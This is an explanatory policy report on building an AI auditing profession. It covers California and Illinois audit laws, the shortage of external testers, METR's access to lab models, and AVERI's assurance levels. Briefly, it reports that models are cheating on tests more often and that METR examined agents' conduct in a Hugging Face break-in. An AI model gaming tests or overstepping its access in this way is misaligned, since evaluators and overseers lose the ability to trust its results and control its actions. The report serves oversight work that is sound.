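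California has passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that will help create a profession of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. According to Moses, the criteria for SB 813's verifiers are due by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, from 2029. The governor has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

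### Are there enough auditors?

Too few independent people have the skills and access to examine frontier developers thoroughly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers sometimes get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection to it and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests of hacking ability are becoming too expensive for some of them to build. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says models are also cheating on tests more often.

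Access has improved in some cases, though it has depended on the companies' cooperation. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over its report. This is a reasonable compromise, though a company could still stop METR from publishing the fact that best supported a criticism. METR has since investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

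The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to make auditing AI developers a regular profession. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), its founding paper had 47 co-authors and defined four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper argues that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to unpublished information, and AVERI has run a pilot to show one way of providing it. The institute supported the Illinois bill that will make audits compulsory from 2028. That requirement will create the first guaranteed demand for auditors, who have about a year to prepare.

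The pool of experts is small enough to make independence difficult. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has moved to the California office that receives developers' incident reports, another to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge but carry the same risk of regulatory capture that bank regulators face.

The shortage is worse for testing models than for testing governance, which needs less technical expertise. An experienced auditor from an accounting firm could establish when the risk officer received the results, who overruled the officer and whether the board found out. A mixed team could therefore start testing the governance controls now, while its few specialists assessed the quality of the evidence the risk officer received.
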